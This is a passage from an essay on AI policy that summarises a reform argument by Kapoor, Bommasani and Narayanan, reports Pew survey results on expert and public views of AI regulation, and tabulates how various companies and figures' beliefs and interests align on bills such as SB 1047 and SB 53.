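Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for reform on different grounds in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change, which will be slower. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want to reform and repair the kinds of institution that Andreessen treats as enemies in his manifesto. Their argument depends on having time for reform, and people who expect AI to automate its own development soon will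 doubt that.

### What researchers want

Founders and investors don't speak for everyone in AI. For *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American experts, most of whom had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the country. But 56% of them worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 58% of the public.

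About 53% of the AI experts Pew surveyed had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Most AI experts therefore appear to want more from institutions they don't trust, the opposite of what we would expect if they were anti-institutional. However, Pew surveyed them in late 2024, before Trump's second term and before the models that alarmed the White House, and conference speakers are not a random sample of the profession. Distrust is also common among the public, with nearly half of respondents in the Little Tech Association's poll saying they did not trust any of the listed institutions, from small businesses to Congress, to manage AI.

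### Where belief and interest point in different directions

The table compares some of the main groups. "Interest" means a financial or competitive stake, and the last column is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Group | Stated belief | Interest | Position | Do belief and interest point in different directions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Growth is good and regulators obstruct it | Investments in AI start-ups | Light federal law that overrides state laws | No on light regulation; yes on preemption, if they value competition between governments |
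| Meta, 2024 | Open models spread power | Freedom to release models without liability | Opposed SB 1047 | No |
| Start-up founders who opposed SB 1047 | Regulation protects large firms | Exempt from the bill, but dependent on open models | Opposed SB 1047 | Partly |
| Musk, 2024 | AI could be catastrophic; most regulators do harm | xAI, which the bill covered | Supported SB 1047 | Yes |
| Employees who signed the SB 1047 letter | Powerful models could cause severe harm | Shares in AI companies | Supported SB 1047 | Yes |
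| OpenAI's leaders | Superintelligence needs limits | Releasing products and staying ahead | Opposed SB 1047; proposed shared limits in 2026 | Yes, unless the limits would preserve their lead |
| Anthropic on state laws | Developers should have to disclose how they manage risks | Rules close to what it already does | Endorsed SB 53 | Mostly no |
| Anthropic on the Pentagon | Some military and surveillance uses are unacceptable | Government contracts | Refused to drop its conditions | Yes |
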